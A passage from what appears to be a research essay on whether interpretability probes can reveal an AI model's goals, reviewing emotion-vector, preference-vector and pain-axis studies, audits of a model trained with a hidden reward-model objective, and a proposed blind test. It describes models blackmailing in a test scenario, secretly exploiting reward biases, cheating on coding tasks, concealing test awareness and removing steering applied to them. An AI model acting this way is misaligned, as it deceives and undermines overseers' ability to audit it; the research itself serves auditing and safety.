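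But the model had noticed early on that the problem was underspecified, so it may have decided that the trivial case was a fair reading of the request. The signal rose again when the model briefly doubted that this approach would work. To find out what the model believed, researchers could copy the conversation up to where the signal dropped and ask the model in the copy whether the trivial case would satisfy the user. If it answered no, the drop would be better evidence that the model wanted something other than the proof the user had asked for.

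## Whose goals the evaluations belong to

A user tells a coding agent that a test has failed again and that her manager, who promised customers a release on Friday, is furious. A probe reads "this is bad". Bad for whom? There are at least four candidates:

| Candidate | What the failed test might hinder | What should change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the text | The manager's promise to customers | A manager who wants something else |
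| The user | Her wish for working code | A user who wants something else |
| The current persona | The assistant's aim of being helpful | A different character for the model to play |
| The model apart from any persona | A goal that training gave the network, such as passing tests | Further training, but not a new character |

The last two are the hardest to tell apart. The same network can write as a helpful assistant, a villain or a bored teenager. Some people suspect that a single underlying agent, with its own preferences, plays all these characters. They nickname it the "Shoggoth", after a shape-shifting monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. If this agent exists, its goals should remain when the model switches characters, whereas a persona's goals should disappear.

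### One signal for the speaker and another for the listener

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors, which they had built from stories, distinguish the user's emotions from the assistant's. They wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's, including one from a user who had just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They read the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets were nearly unrelated (*r* = 0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply better (*r* = 0.87) than the earlier readings (*r* = 0.59). The position of a reading therefore gives some indication of whose emotion it concerns.

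To find out whether the model keeps a special signal for the assistant, the researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They computed separate vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turn. This could have produced four different sets of directions, but there were only two:

| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
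|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

Vectors with the same label in this table were very similar, and vectors with different labels were nearly perpendicular. The results changed little when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant. The model seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, with none reserved for the assistant.

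The same vector can respond to different characters' situations, which makes it easy to attribute a reading to the wrong character. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the executive Kyle is about to restrict what the assistant Alex can do. The "desperate" vector's activation rose sharply when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair private. It was high again when Alex worked out that the restrictions would start in seven minutes. The first rise concerned Kyle's marriage, and the second concerned Alex's own situation.

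Sofroniew and colleagues also compared six versions of the blackmail prompt and found that blackmail was more common on versions with higher "desperate" readings. When they averaged the signal over the whole prompt, the average included Kyle's desperation as well as anything that concerned Alex. They found the same pattern at the colon before Alex's reply, which is better evidence about Alex.

In their unsuccessful search for a lasting emotional signal, the researchers trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. They used five kinds of dialogue:

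| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The probe failed on ordinary documents, so it had probably learned quirks of these artificial dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if a lasting state exists, the model either represents it nonlinearly or looks it up when needed. Some evidence suggests that models look emotions up. After Claude read that one person was calm and another was not, its "calm" signal returned in the later layers when the text mentioned the calm person again.

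A model might retrieve goals in the same way. If so, an agent could work toward correct code for hours without a "correct code" signal that stayed on throughout. A probe that found nothing between events would then be weak evidence that the agent had no such goal.

### A preference signal that changes with the persona

Emotion vectors come from stories about characters, so it isn't surprising that they apply to characters in general. Gilg and colleagues started instead from what models choose. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real chatbot requests, maths problems and harmful requests, and repeatedly asked a model to pick one of two tasks to complete. They then gave each task a utility, a number chosen so that the differences between these numbers best accounted for the model's choices. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of each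 task description, and they call the probe's weights the preference vector.

They did this for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. The table shows how well the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of tasks it had not seen:

| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar topics | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Tasks on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

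A probe could do well here by learning that the model likes stories and dislikes fraud, without finding any evaluation. For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers describing its content. This probe did worse than the first for both models studied, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics.

Better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. When an instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" came before tasks about cheese, the change in the probe's reading correlated with the change in the model's choices (*r* of about 0.95). In a subtler test, the model read a ten-sentence biography of the character it was to play, with one sentence changed between versions. For example, the character either was fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them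 dull. Of 50 tasks, the one matching the edited sentence showed the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The researchers steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. It chose that task about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering was similarly effective when one task was harmful and the other was not. But the researchers could not produce this effect in Qwen, so the evidence that the vector controls choice comes from one model.

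They then asked Gemma to play Damien Kross, a man who enjoys other people's suffering. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied a response that carried out the request. The probe read the activations at the end of each response. A negative number in this table means that the harmful version had the lower reading:

| Harmful reading minus harmless reading | Assistant | Evil persona |
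|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The requests and responses were the same for both personas, but the preference vector's comparison changed sign. The text encoder's comparison did not, although the encoder also received the persona's description. With another persona, which believed it had subjective experiences but had no taste for cruelty, the difference shrank without reversing. We would expect these results if the preference vector tracks what is good by the current persona's standards.

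The evil persona reversed the sign of the difference only on Gemma, and only at the end of the response. It moved the difference towards zero but not past it at the end of the user's request on Gemma, and at both points on Qwen.

### Do the personas share a way of representing preferences?

Gilg and colleagues also measured Gemma's preferences when it was prompted to play six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character named Damien Kross. If the probe trained on the Assistant had learned only what the Assistant likes, it should predict another persona's preferences no better than the Assistant's own preferences do. For Kross, that would mean a correlation of −0.15, because he tends to like what the Assistant dislikes. The probe's predictions correlated with his preferences at +0.24. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences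 better than the first persona's own preferences did.

Steering with the Assistant's preference vector also worked on the other personas, moving the rate at which they chose the steered task from about 5% to about 95% on average. The researchers could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which suggests that the vector doesn't work by making the model follow its persona's instructions more closely. If it did, the evil persona should have become more inclined to choose harmful tasks, whichever task the researchers steered.

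In open-ended conversation, the same push could make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it had no measurable effect on the Assistant's evilness. This fits the idea that the vector represents "good, as far as this character is concerned". But a stronger push raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, which fits less well because it is hard to describe as making the Assistant more like itself.

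The experiments suggest that Gemma reuses some of the same machinery to represent what different characters want. The characters can still have different goals, just as the same kitchen scales work for someone who wants more sugar and someone who wants less. Whether Gemma also has wants that don't depend on the character is a separate question.

### Looking for a preference beneath the personas

The evil persona's reversal was only about a quarter as large as the Assistant's original preference. One explanation is that the readings combine a part that depends on the persona with a fixed dislike of harm. Suppose that the evil persona likes harm exactly as much as the Assistant dislikes it. The fixed part would then be the average of the two readings:

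(−4.52 + 1.15) / 2 = −1.7

and the part that changes would be 2.8 in either direction. But we have no independent reason to think that the two personas' feelings are equally strong. Gemma may simply play a villain less wholeheartedly than it plays an assistant, in which case there needn't be a fixed part at all.

Gilg and colleagues looked for a constant bias in the probes' mistakes. Suppose a probe trained on the mathematician predicts the slacker's preferences and gets some of them wrong. The mistakes should lean towards what the Assistant likes if the Assistant's preferences persist under every persona, and towards what the mathematician likes if the probe only reflects some of the preferences of the persona it was trained on.

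They tested this on 30 combinations of personas, leaving the Assistant out of both roles. After they removed the influence of the target persona's real preferences, the predictions correlated with the training persona's preferences at 0.67 and with the Assistant's at 0.29. When they also removed the training persona's influence, what remained resembled the mathematician's preferences most and the Assistant's second, though two other personas were about as close as the Assistant. They found no clear sign of a preference that all the personas share.

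This is evidence against an Assistant hidden beneath the other characters, but there could still be an underlying agent whose preferences differ from those of every persona in the study. The tasks were also poorly suited to revealing some goals. A model with a hidden goal of passing tests might have no preference between writing a poem and solving an equation.

Prompted personas are also a special case, because the same network can drop them as soon as the prompt changes. The harder question is what happens when training changes a model's preferences, and here the evidence conflicts:

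- Other researchers had trained eleven characters into copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on the ordinary version predicted each character's preferences better than the ordinary version's own preferences did.
- Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist. The ordinary Assistant's probe was useless on it, with a correlation of −0.10. A probe trained on the sadist itself reached 0.71.

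The two experiments differ in model, size and type of training, so it is unclear which difference matters. The sadist result is worrying for the search for unknown goals, because a model whose training has gone wrong is the one we would most want to examine. The sadist's activations contained the information, but a researcher with only a probe from the normal model would have missed it.

### Good and bad places, whoever visits them

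In Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment, the text stayed the same and the valence steering was off when the models chose. The effect must therefore have come from the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier words so the model can reuse them.

In one example conversation, OLMo-2-32B already favoured Zone W6 over Zone H0 by odds of about 6 to 1. Positive steering during the passages about W6 raised the odds to about 34 to 1, with the text of the conversation unchanged. When the researchers asked models which zone they would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering did more than make the models more likely to output one name.

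This shows that an evaluation can persist where Sofroniew and colleagues suggested a lasting emotional state might be. The evaluation could be a memory of how the model felt or a belief about the zone.

To find out, Berg and Kaiser replaced "You are now in Zone K7" with "Maya is now in Zone K7" and rewrote the passages to describe Maya's visit. They steered only during those passages, then asked the model for its own choice. If the model had stored a record of its own state, steering during its own visits should have affected that choice more than steering during Maya's. The table shows the effect of steering during Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering during the model's own. A ratio of 1 means the two effects were equal.

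| | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, with the model told it will be sent to a zone | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | not tested |

The near-perfect equality in the first row depends partly on the wording of the question. Across all wordings, the ratio ranged from 0.64 to 1.22. When both visitors appeared in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did, while Maya's visits had the larger effect on the zone it expected Maya to choose. The model keeps some track of who went where, but the difference is modest.

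A third character, Sam, had never been to either zone. The steering moved the model's prediction of Sam's choice at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly attaches the evaluation to the zone, so that it can inform the choice of anyone who has to choose.

That needn't mean the model has no preferences of its own. If a friend gets food poisoning at a restaurant, we avoid the restaurant too, because we also want to stay well. A model with its own goals could learn from Maya's bad experience in the same way. But the result does mean we can't infer whose goal an evaluation reflects from its effect on the model's choices. If a negative evaluation of a failed test makes a coding agent change its plan, that evaluation might have begun as a representation of how the user would take the news.

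### A signal for harm aimed at the model

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, report a signal that does depend on whom an event affects. They computed a "pain" direction for each of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. To do this, they took the model's average activations for sentences about painful situations, such as humiliation, grief or repeated failure, and subtracted the average for other sentences, including ones about fear, anger and pleasant bodily sensations. They then removed the variation that was most prominent in the painless sentences.

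Next, they read this direction at the end of 420 short conversations, just before the model's reply. In some, the user insulted the model, repeatedly rejected its work or tried to convince it that its memory was wrong. In others, the user was grieving, injured or in crisis. They later added 60 conversations in which the user was kind to the model. The numbers are averages over the 25 models, measured in standard deviations from each model's average for the 420 conversations:

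| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| A suffering user | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Neutral conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |
| Kindness towards the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |

The pain reading was higher for harm to the model than for a suffering user in all 25 models. The other three directions were, on average, higher for the suffering user. A general signal for bad news can't explain this, because a user's grief is also bad news.

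Word choice alone accounts for little of the gap between conversations in which people insult a chatbot and those in which people are grieving, although the two groups use different words. When Tagliabue and colleagues built the same direction from word embeddings, which ignore context, the gap ranged from −0.44 to +0.30. In the language models it was +1.03.

They also redirected the insults from the model to the user, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". In the three categories they rewrote, the pain signal's rise above the neutral conversations shrank by about half. This is good evidence that the target matters, although a user who calls himself an idiot may also seem to be suffering, which by itself lowers the signal.

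Some of the signal may come from the user merely talking about the model. Even kind messages scored 0.32 above the neutral average, about two fifths of the rise for harmful messages. But some types of neutral conversation scored about as high as the kind messages, so this comparison is only rough.

Threats to shut the model down produced a different pattern, with readings of +0.70 for fear and only +0.23 for pain. The fear direction also responds to users in trouble, so we can't use it to tell whose goal is under threat or to conclude that the models want to keep running.

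The pain signal may not be about the model itself. The readings came just before the assistant's reply, so a direction for "whoever speaks next is being hurt" would give the same results as one for "I am being hurt". Tagliabue and colleagues say their results do not settle whether the signal concerns the network, the Assistant persona, a character the conversation assigns, or the next speaker.

The results from the base models, which have not been trained to be assistants, favour the broader reading. Of the 25 models, 11 were base models, and all 11 showed the same gap between harm to the model and harm to the user. If a base model processes a conversation as a plain transcript, representing one of the speakers as itself would do little to help it predict the text. Tracking who has just been insulted would help, because that affects what the person will say next.

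Steering also casts doubt on whether the signal reveals a goal of self-protection. Tagliabue and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards pain and had it choose between two buttons. They had first trained it to stop denying that an AI feels pain, because otherwise it rarely engaged with the task.

| Choice | Without steering | Steered towards pain |
|---|---|---|
| Relieve its own pain instead of doing nothing | 86% | 56% |
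| Delete the user's photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights instead of doing nothing | 5% | 75% |

The steered model favored relief less and deletion more, the opposite of what an agent trying to protect itself should do. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times in 52% of cases. Random directions produced far fewer of these destructive choices, and the model still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering hadn't impaired the model generally. It seems to have disrupted how the model weighs consequences. Either way, the choices don't identify anything the model was trying to protect.

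### The persona's goals or the model's?

The best argument for attributing these evaluations to the persona is that changing the persona can reverse them. Gemma represented the same response to the same harmful request as worse than its harmless counterpart when playing the Assistant, and as better when playing Damien Kross. The speaker experiments suggest how this could happen. To predict human writing, a model has to track what matters to whoever is speaking, and it can apply the same machinery to the assistant when it writes as one. The assistant's goals would then be real enough to steer the model's choices, but they would last only while the model was playing that character.

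The most persuasive evidence that some evaluations belong to the model comes from an experiment in which OLMo-2-32B could remove steering from its own activations. Berg and Kaiser told the model that they were applying an "adjustment", without saying what it did, and gave it a command to clear the adjustment. The model used the command on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was strongly negative, 21% when it was negative but half as strong, 4% to 5% when it was positive, and about 7% when it was random.

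Nobody had given the model a goal that the negative state hindered, or a character who would dislike that state. In one transcript, the model cleared the adjustment and wrote in the same reply that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. If the assistant persona is a character with no feelings to protect, something else seems to have caused the choice.

The "functional welfare" axis in the maze-trained models also supports this view, since those models learned from points rather than from a character description.

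But a persona needn't be consistent. A person may insist that nothing is wrong while leaving the room, and a model trained on human writing could produce an assistant who does something similar. The result may also depend on the particular direction. When Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure on OLMo with their pain direction, the model cleared it on only 2% to 5% of turns, less often than it cleared random directions (7% to 9%). If the model had a general goal of escaping bad internal states, we would expect it to escape this one too.

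Determining whether the evaluations belong to the persona or to the network requires experiments that change only the persona. The pain-axis study can't distinguish the two, because an insult to "you" is aimed at both the assistant and the network that generates its text. The reset tool could be used for such an experiment, but OLMo used it only as an ordinary assistant. If OLMo removed negative steering just as often while playing a character who relished misery, the persona would be a poor explanation for that behavior.

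Gilg and colleagues did change the persona in their experiments, and their results for choices between tasks mostly suggest that the evaluations reflect the persona's preferences rather than the model's. This evidence comes largely from Gemma and from characters that a prompt can switch on and off. In everyday use, a coding agent's persona is nearly always the default assistant, so the assistant's goals are the most likely to shape the code. But if training had taught the network to pass tests whatever character it was playing, telling it to be a more honest programmer might change how it described its work without changing what it was trying to achieve.

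## How the inference could be tested, and what could make it fail

To test the inference, one team could train models to pursue goals of its choosing, and a second team could try to identify those goals from the models' appraisals. Nobody appears to have carried out the protocol proposed below.

### A blind test with known goals

1. The first team makes 18 copies of an open model. It trains six to pass tests, six to write correct code and six to finish early, in such a way that all 18 behave much alike on ordinary tasks. It then puts them in new situations where these goals conflict, such as a task with a mistaken test, and replaces any copy that doesn't act on its intended goal.
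2. The second team trains probes for goal relevance, goal congruence and coping potential on the original model. It uses mazes, board games and negotiations, but no programming, and keeps only the probes that pass the goal-swap test.
3. Every copy reads about the same events in the same words. The second team takes its readings before the copy replies, then asks what the copy believed about each event.
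4. The second team calculates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule, using a forward model that it wrote down before it saw any readings.
5. The first team reveals the goals, and both teams compare them with the answers.

Three events show what the forward model might predict:

| Event | Passing the tests | Correct code | Finishing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes a valid test that the code fails | good | bad | good |
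| The user cancels the task before the tests run | bad | bad | good |
| The test server goes down | bad | bad | bad |

The first two events are enough to separate the three goals, and the outage provides a check on the probe. If a copy's reading doesn't fall when the server goes down, the probe probably doesn't work on that copy.

A team that guessed at random would get six of the 18 copies right on average, and 11 or more only about 1.4% of the time. The number of copies matters more than the number of events, because a thousand readings from one copy still concern only one goal. The scoring should also penalize confident mistakes. One way is to give the second team a penalty of −log₂ *P* for each copy, where *P* is the probability it gave to the true goal. The penalty is 1.6 bits if the team gives all three goals equal probability, 0.5 if it gives the true goal 70%, and 6.6 if it gives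 the true goal 1%.

A few extra copies should pursue a goal that isn't on the second team's list, such as writing the shortest possible code. The second team can allow for this by adding a "none of these" option, under which each reading is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose the probe is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the best goal on the list correctly predicts only five of ten readings. Those readings have a probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ under that goal and 0.5¹⁰ under "none of these", which is about nine times as high.

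### What the appraisals have to beat

Even a good score wouldn't justify the method if something simpler did as well.

| Simpler method | What it uses | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | What each copy does on ordinary tasks | The probes add nothing |
| Asking the model | What each copy writes about its own goals | There is no need to look inside |
| Text encoder | The events and each copy's replies | The wording gives the goal away |
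| Goal probe | Activations from other copies with known goals | Measuring appraisals is an unnecessary detour |

The first comparison has to exclude behaviour in situations where the goals conflict, since the first team used that behaviour to confirm what the goals were. Auditors can also create such situations, and they may not need probes if the model behaves naturally in them. The case for using probes is strongest when a model might recognise the situation as a test.

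Asking a model about its goals takes little effort and might work on copies that have no reason to lie. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for caution when asking a model whether it suspected a test, and both also apply to asking about goals. A follow-up question lets the model draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while working, and a deceptive model may not answer honestly.

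A text encoder that sees only the events can't tell the copies apart, because the copies all receive the same text, but it could if the prompts mentioned the goals. Gilg and colleagues found that the instruction "you must lie" reversed their text-encoder probe's ratings of true and false statements, although neither matters to an encoder. So the first team should instil the goals through training instead of instructions.

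The goal probe may be the hardest to beat, since it can use any trace that training left in the activations. But it needs labelled examples of every goal, so a fair comparison would leave the copies whose goal is to finish early out of its training set, then test whether the appraisals can identify them.

### Reading a hidden objective directly

Auditors have already uncovered a hidden goal without using appraisals. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to test auditing methods, giving it a secret objective concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first read invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in all reward models, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to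 exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied on access to the training data, where auditors could find the documents. The researchers tried to work without that access by translating activations into English. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns activations *h* into a short description, and the second uses only that description to reconstruct the activations as *ĥ*. Training minimizes the squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|², and the trained autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

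An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given this tool. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found that the descriptions labelled this as a case of "known reward model biases". Auditors with the tool could identify the root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a fixed set of learned features, did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the biases.

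The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens. The tool also started as a copy of the audited model, so it may already have contained information about the Oxford study, and some of its output could have come from its own stored information.

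Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations changes the final layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix *J*. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

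scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

where norm rescales the activations and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to choose its next word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally dispose the model to use, now or later.

The researchers applied the lens to the model with the secret objective just as it began to answer ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25, but neither was ever in the top 25 for a comparison model without the objective. The difference is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick them out from a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

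### Does the model pursue the goal or only know about it?

Both methods may have detected what the model knew instead of what it was pursuing. In the auditing task, a report counted as successful if it showed that the model knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon. To tell these apart, researchers could examine a copy trained on the Oxford documents but not trained to exploit the biases. If its activations produced the same descriptions, those descriptions would be poor evidence of what a model is pursuing.

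Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that this is a real danger. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first by reading documents about ways to cheat and then through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they looked for words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the response. These words were already prominent before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more prominent, so the signal may partly reflect a tendency to cheat, but reading about cheating was enough to produce much of it.

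Appraisals might better distinguish a model whose goal is a high score from one that merely knows about reward-model biases. Only the first would have reason to evaluate a chocolate-free recipe as a setback. To check, researchers could tell the model with the secret objective that the reward model now penalises chocolate. If its evaluation of chocolate reversed, its goal would seem to be the score and not the chocolate.

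Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the model's activations, and used the second half of the tool to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Steering at a single token with the difference between the two sets of activations made the model choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector.

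The model's belief about what earns a reward therefore seems to affect its choice. This comes closer to showing that the model pursues a goal than finding the word "reward" in its activations would. But the formula was in the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the behaviour was brittle, so we can infer little from this about what goals the model pursues in other situations.

Methods that put activations into words can also suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of, which appraisals can't do. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian long before the reply, which led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. An auditor could use such descriptions to list candidate goals, then use appraisals to test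 which of them the model pursues.

### Emotion probes in audits

Anthropic has already used emotion probes to examine its models. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview traced emotion signals through the 847 failed attempts to run commands and the incorrect proof. In both cases, the auditors knew what the user had asked for, and they used the signals to help describe how the model reacted, not to identify an unknown goal.

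Sofroniew and colleagues searched more widely, running their probes on transcripts from over 6,000 evaluation scenarios and reading the 50 transcripts with the highest average signal for each emotion. In one, a user wanted features that would "maximize engagement" among young, low-income players who spent heavily on a game of chance. The "angry" signal was high while Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the harms, lower as it refused, and much lower when it offered other help.

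This could mean that the request hindered a goal of protecting people and that refusing removed the threat. But the signal could also be tracking descriptions of exploitation, which appear in the passage about harms but not in the offer of help. A better test would keep the description of the players and change the request to one for help getting them to spend less. If the signal reflects what the assistant is about to do to the players, it should then fall.

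Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest using the probes as live monitors, so that a surge in the "desperate" reading would trigger closer checks or human review. A monitor could be useful without anyone knowing the model's goal, even if reverse appraisal failed completely, because steering towards "desperate" makes cheating more likely whatever the agent is desperate for.

### When the probe learns the event

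A congruence probe may learn that deleted tests are usually bad news without relating the deletion to any goal. A control task can reveal part of this problem. It retrains the probe with one random label for each type of event, such as "good" for every deleted test. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is called selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 87% on the control has a selectivity of 3 points, so it may have done little more than memorise types of event.

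A probe can have high selectivity and still detect a property other than congruence. For example, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, with average readings 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. The proposed protocol guards against this because every copy reads the same events. A statement is equally true for all 18 copies, so a probe that detected only truth couldn't identify which of them had the goal of finishing early.

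### When training moves the signal

The probes come from the original model, but the first team's training may change how the copies represent evaluations. In an extreme case, Gilg and colleagues found that a probe from the ordinary assistant failed on a copy trained to be a sadist. Smaller changes can also mislead. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training raised readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered readings for others such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and difficult prompts (*r* = 0.90).

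If the first team's training had a similar effect on one copy, all of that copy's readings might be low, and the second team could wrongly conclude that every event had hindered the copy's goals. The second team should therefore compare each event with neutral ones on the same copy, such as a change to the editor's background colour. It could then use the server outage to confirm that bad news still lowers the reading.

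The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the secret objective, natural language autoencoders' descriptions of a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those of a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The second team could choose the layer using events like the outage, whose effect doesn't depend on which of the three goals a copy has.

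None of these checks accounts for the difference between short test messages and real work. A coding agent may read thousands of lines between setbacks, so some of the events should come in the middle of long sessions.

### When the model recognises the test

A copy that suspects it is being tested may evaluate events by how they will make it look. It might, for example, welcome the deletion of a valid test as a chance to object and appear honest, even though its goal is to pass. The probe's reading would be accurate, but the interpretation based on the forward model would be wrong.

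Models often suspect a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as suspicious if any description clearly referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never voiced a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, the method flagged 2 of 50 responses, both from conversations about designing evaluations.

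Suspecting that it is being tested can also keep a model from showing a tendency it has. Gurnee and colleagues ran the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six versions of the blackmail scenario, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. They then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations. The model now said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

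The second team could use the same technique and check whether its answers changed. With coding agents, though, the team would need to choose the words carefully. Gurnee and colleagues' list also includes "testing", "mock", "dummy" and "benchmark", which are everyday programming terms, so removing all of them might damage a copy's understanding of the events the team wants it to evaluate. It may be safer to make the tasks more realistic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations in this way, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every one, although some of the differences were within the noise.

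### When the model hides its reaction

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them, which could lead to other kinds of dishonesty. They looked for hidden emotions using dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a third promotion but calmly praises the colleague who got the job. They wrote 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairings of 15 emotions and computed a vector for each hidden emotion.

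These vectors turned out to represent something else, which the researchers call emotion deflection. The vector for hidden anger activates when someone says "I am not angry" in a situation that would make most people angry. Steering with the hidden-desperation vector made a character whose marriage was falling apart answer, "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down." The deflection vectors have very little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

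The anger-deflection signal rose as the assistant Alex drafted a polite blackmail email, while the ordinary "angry" signal stayed fairly low. Steering along the anger-deflection vector had little or no effect on how often blackmail occurred. This counts against the interpretation that Alex was secretly angry, because steering toward suppressed anger should make blackmail more common. The vector also responded to some very positive messages, which the researchers can't explain.

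An auditor could still use a deflection signal to decide where to look. If the signal rose when a coding agent read about a deleted test and replied "No problem", the model would be representing a reaction that fit the situation but was missing from the reply. That reaction might be the agent's own, or only the one a human programmer would have had.

An experiment on preferences gives better evidence that an evaluation can persist when the text doesn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. Just after the unwanted choice, the Jacobian lens showed a strong signal for "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been given. The signal was much weaker when the model had to begin with its preferred option, with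 a factual mistake, or with a choice that was wrong for somebody else. This looks like an objection based on the assistant's own preferences, although it concerns the assistant's answer rather than an event that affects a goal.

To find out whether training can remove such a signal, the first team could train six more copies to pass tests while staying calm whatever happens. Researchers have proposed two requirements for experiments on functional welfare that would help interpret the results. A real change should appear in several measures at once, including the model's reasoning, its confidence and how often it refuses harmless requests, and the model should still be able to notice that it is failing. If a calm copy still rushed to fix every failed test but its congruence reading no longer moved, it would have kept its goal, and the probe would be missing whatever the model now uses to register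 failure.

### Which result would count against the idea?

A single failed probe would be weak evidence against the inference, because the information might be in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect. The most damaging result would be that copies with different goals evaluate the same events in the same way. Suppose that every copy's reading falls when the server goes down, that all the copies believe the deleted test was valid, and that a goal probe can tell them apart from the same activations. If the copies whose goal is to pass the tests still evaluate the deletion just as the copies whose goal is correct code do, then their evaluations don't depend on their goals. The evaluations probably follow habits learned from human writing, and a more accurate probe would only measure those habits better.

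The inference could also be correct but unnecessary. The readings might differ between the copies as the forward model predicts, but asking each copy about its goal might identify the goal just as well. Appraisals would then be worth measuring only in models that conceal their goals, so the result for the copies trained to stay calm would matter more than the result for the other 18.
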